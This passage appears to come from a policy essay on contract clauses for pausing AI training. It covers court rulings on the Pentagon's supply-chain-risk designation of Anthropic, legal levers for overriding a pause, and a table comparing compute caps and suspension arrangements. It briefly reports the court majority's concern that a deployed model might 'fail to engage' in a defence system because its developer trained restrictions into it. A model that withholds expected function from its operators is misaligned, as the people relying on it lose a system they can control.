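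Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and struck down one designation. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the California case depended partly on a law that requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive.

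The courts also emphasised different kinds of control. The California judge stressed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic did have access, but the Washington majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority worried a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly built in safety restrictions.

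Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

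Neither court rewrote Anthropic's contract. The government pressured the company by excluding it from other work, and it could do the same to a developer or provider that insisted on pausing a model the military wanted. It might also argue that a provider with the power to halt the model's training could "manipulate" the model. That argument would stretch the September ruling, which concerned a company's changes to its own product.

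An order under the Defense Production Act would be more direct. The Act protects companies from damages for complying with such an order, so a developer that resumed training under one might not owe the $6 million a day. No court has decided whether the government could use the Act to restart a paused training run. The clause could require the developer to tell the evaluator about any order it may lawfully disclose, and to resume only as much training as the order requires.

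The negotiations also show how a few words can make a promise meaningless. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (Zvi, 2026), a blog post that relies partly on private sources, reports that the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable AI systems "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this phrase would let the Pentagon decide that the promise didn't apply. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon and then announced new wording that ruled out intentional domestic "surveillance". Brad Carson, quoted in the post, argued that a hostile government lawyer might not count analysing location data bought from a company as surveillance. A developer's lawyer could similarly argue that reinforcement learning isn't "training", which is why the model clause covers any update to the weights.

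Court proceedings were slow even after the judges expedited the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic filed its Washington case on 9 March and asked two days later for an emergency order suspending the designation. The judges denied the request on 8 April but agreed to expedite the case, and ruled 200 days after the filing. In the 28 days between the request and its denial, the example cluster could have performed almost 10^26 FLOP. In 200 days it could have performed about 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the limit in the model clause.

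A government can also push for more caution than a contract requires. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If a court ordered OpenAI to stop such work, OpenAI would have to obey even if its compute contracts let it continue.

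### The cases compared

No arrangement that companies have used is known to contain all six parts of a pause clause. An independent reviewer and a condition for resuming are the parts most often missing.

| Arrangement and status | Trigger | Information | Reviewer | Required action | Condition for resuming | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap on Microsoft, reported but unpublished | Training above an undisclosed size | Not public | Not public | Train nothing larger | None known | Not public |
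| Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI clause, dropped in 2026 | OpenAI reaches AGI | Mostly not public | OpenAI's board, with an expert panel added in 2025 | Microsoft loses certain rights | None known | Loss of those rights |
| SpaceX's right to reclaim chips, claimed by Musk but unconfirmed | AI actions that "harm humanity" | None stated | None stated | SpaceX takes back the capacity | None stated | Loss of capacity |
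| Anthropic's delayed run, voluntary | Anthropic's own safety standard | Internal records | Anthropic | Delay the start | Anthropic decides that it has met the standard | None |
| AWS and Parler, published terms | Violent posts that broke AWS's rules | Users' posts | AWS | Suspend service | None reported | Loss of service |
| Microsoft and Nayara, contract unpublished | EU sanctions, as Microsoft read them | Not public | Microsoft | Suspend service | None reported; service returned after Nayara sued | Loss of service |
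| Microsoft and the Israeli unit, published terms | Mass surveillance of civilians | Press reports and Microsoft's business records | Microsoft, with an outside law firm | Disable some services | None reported | Loss of those services |
| Microsoft and G42, reported but unpublished | Chinese companies train models | G42's customer checks | Not public | Refuse those customers | None known | Financial penalties through arbitration |
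| Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon, partly public | Mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | No direct view of use | Not public | Do not use Claude for either | None known | Not public |
| Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement, proposed | A model fails a danger test | Notice to the other developers | Third-party tester | Stop work on that model and similar ones | Agreed safety thresholds | Left to the contract |
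| Model clause, an illustration | 10^26 FLOP or a listed ability for review; refusal, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP without approval, for a stop | Notices, training records and access to the model | Independent evaluator | Stop at the next checkpoint | Passed tests or listed safeguards | Suspension, $6 million a day and a court order |
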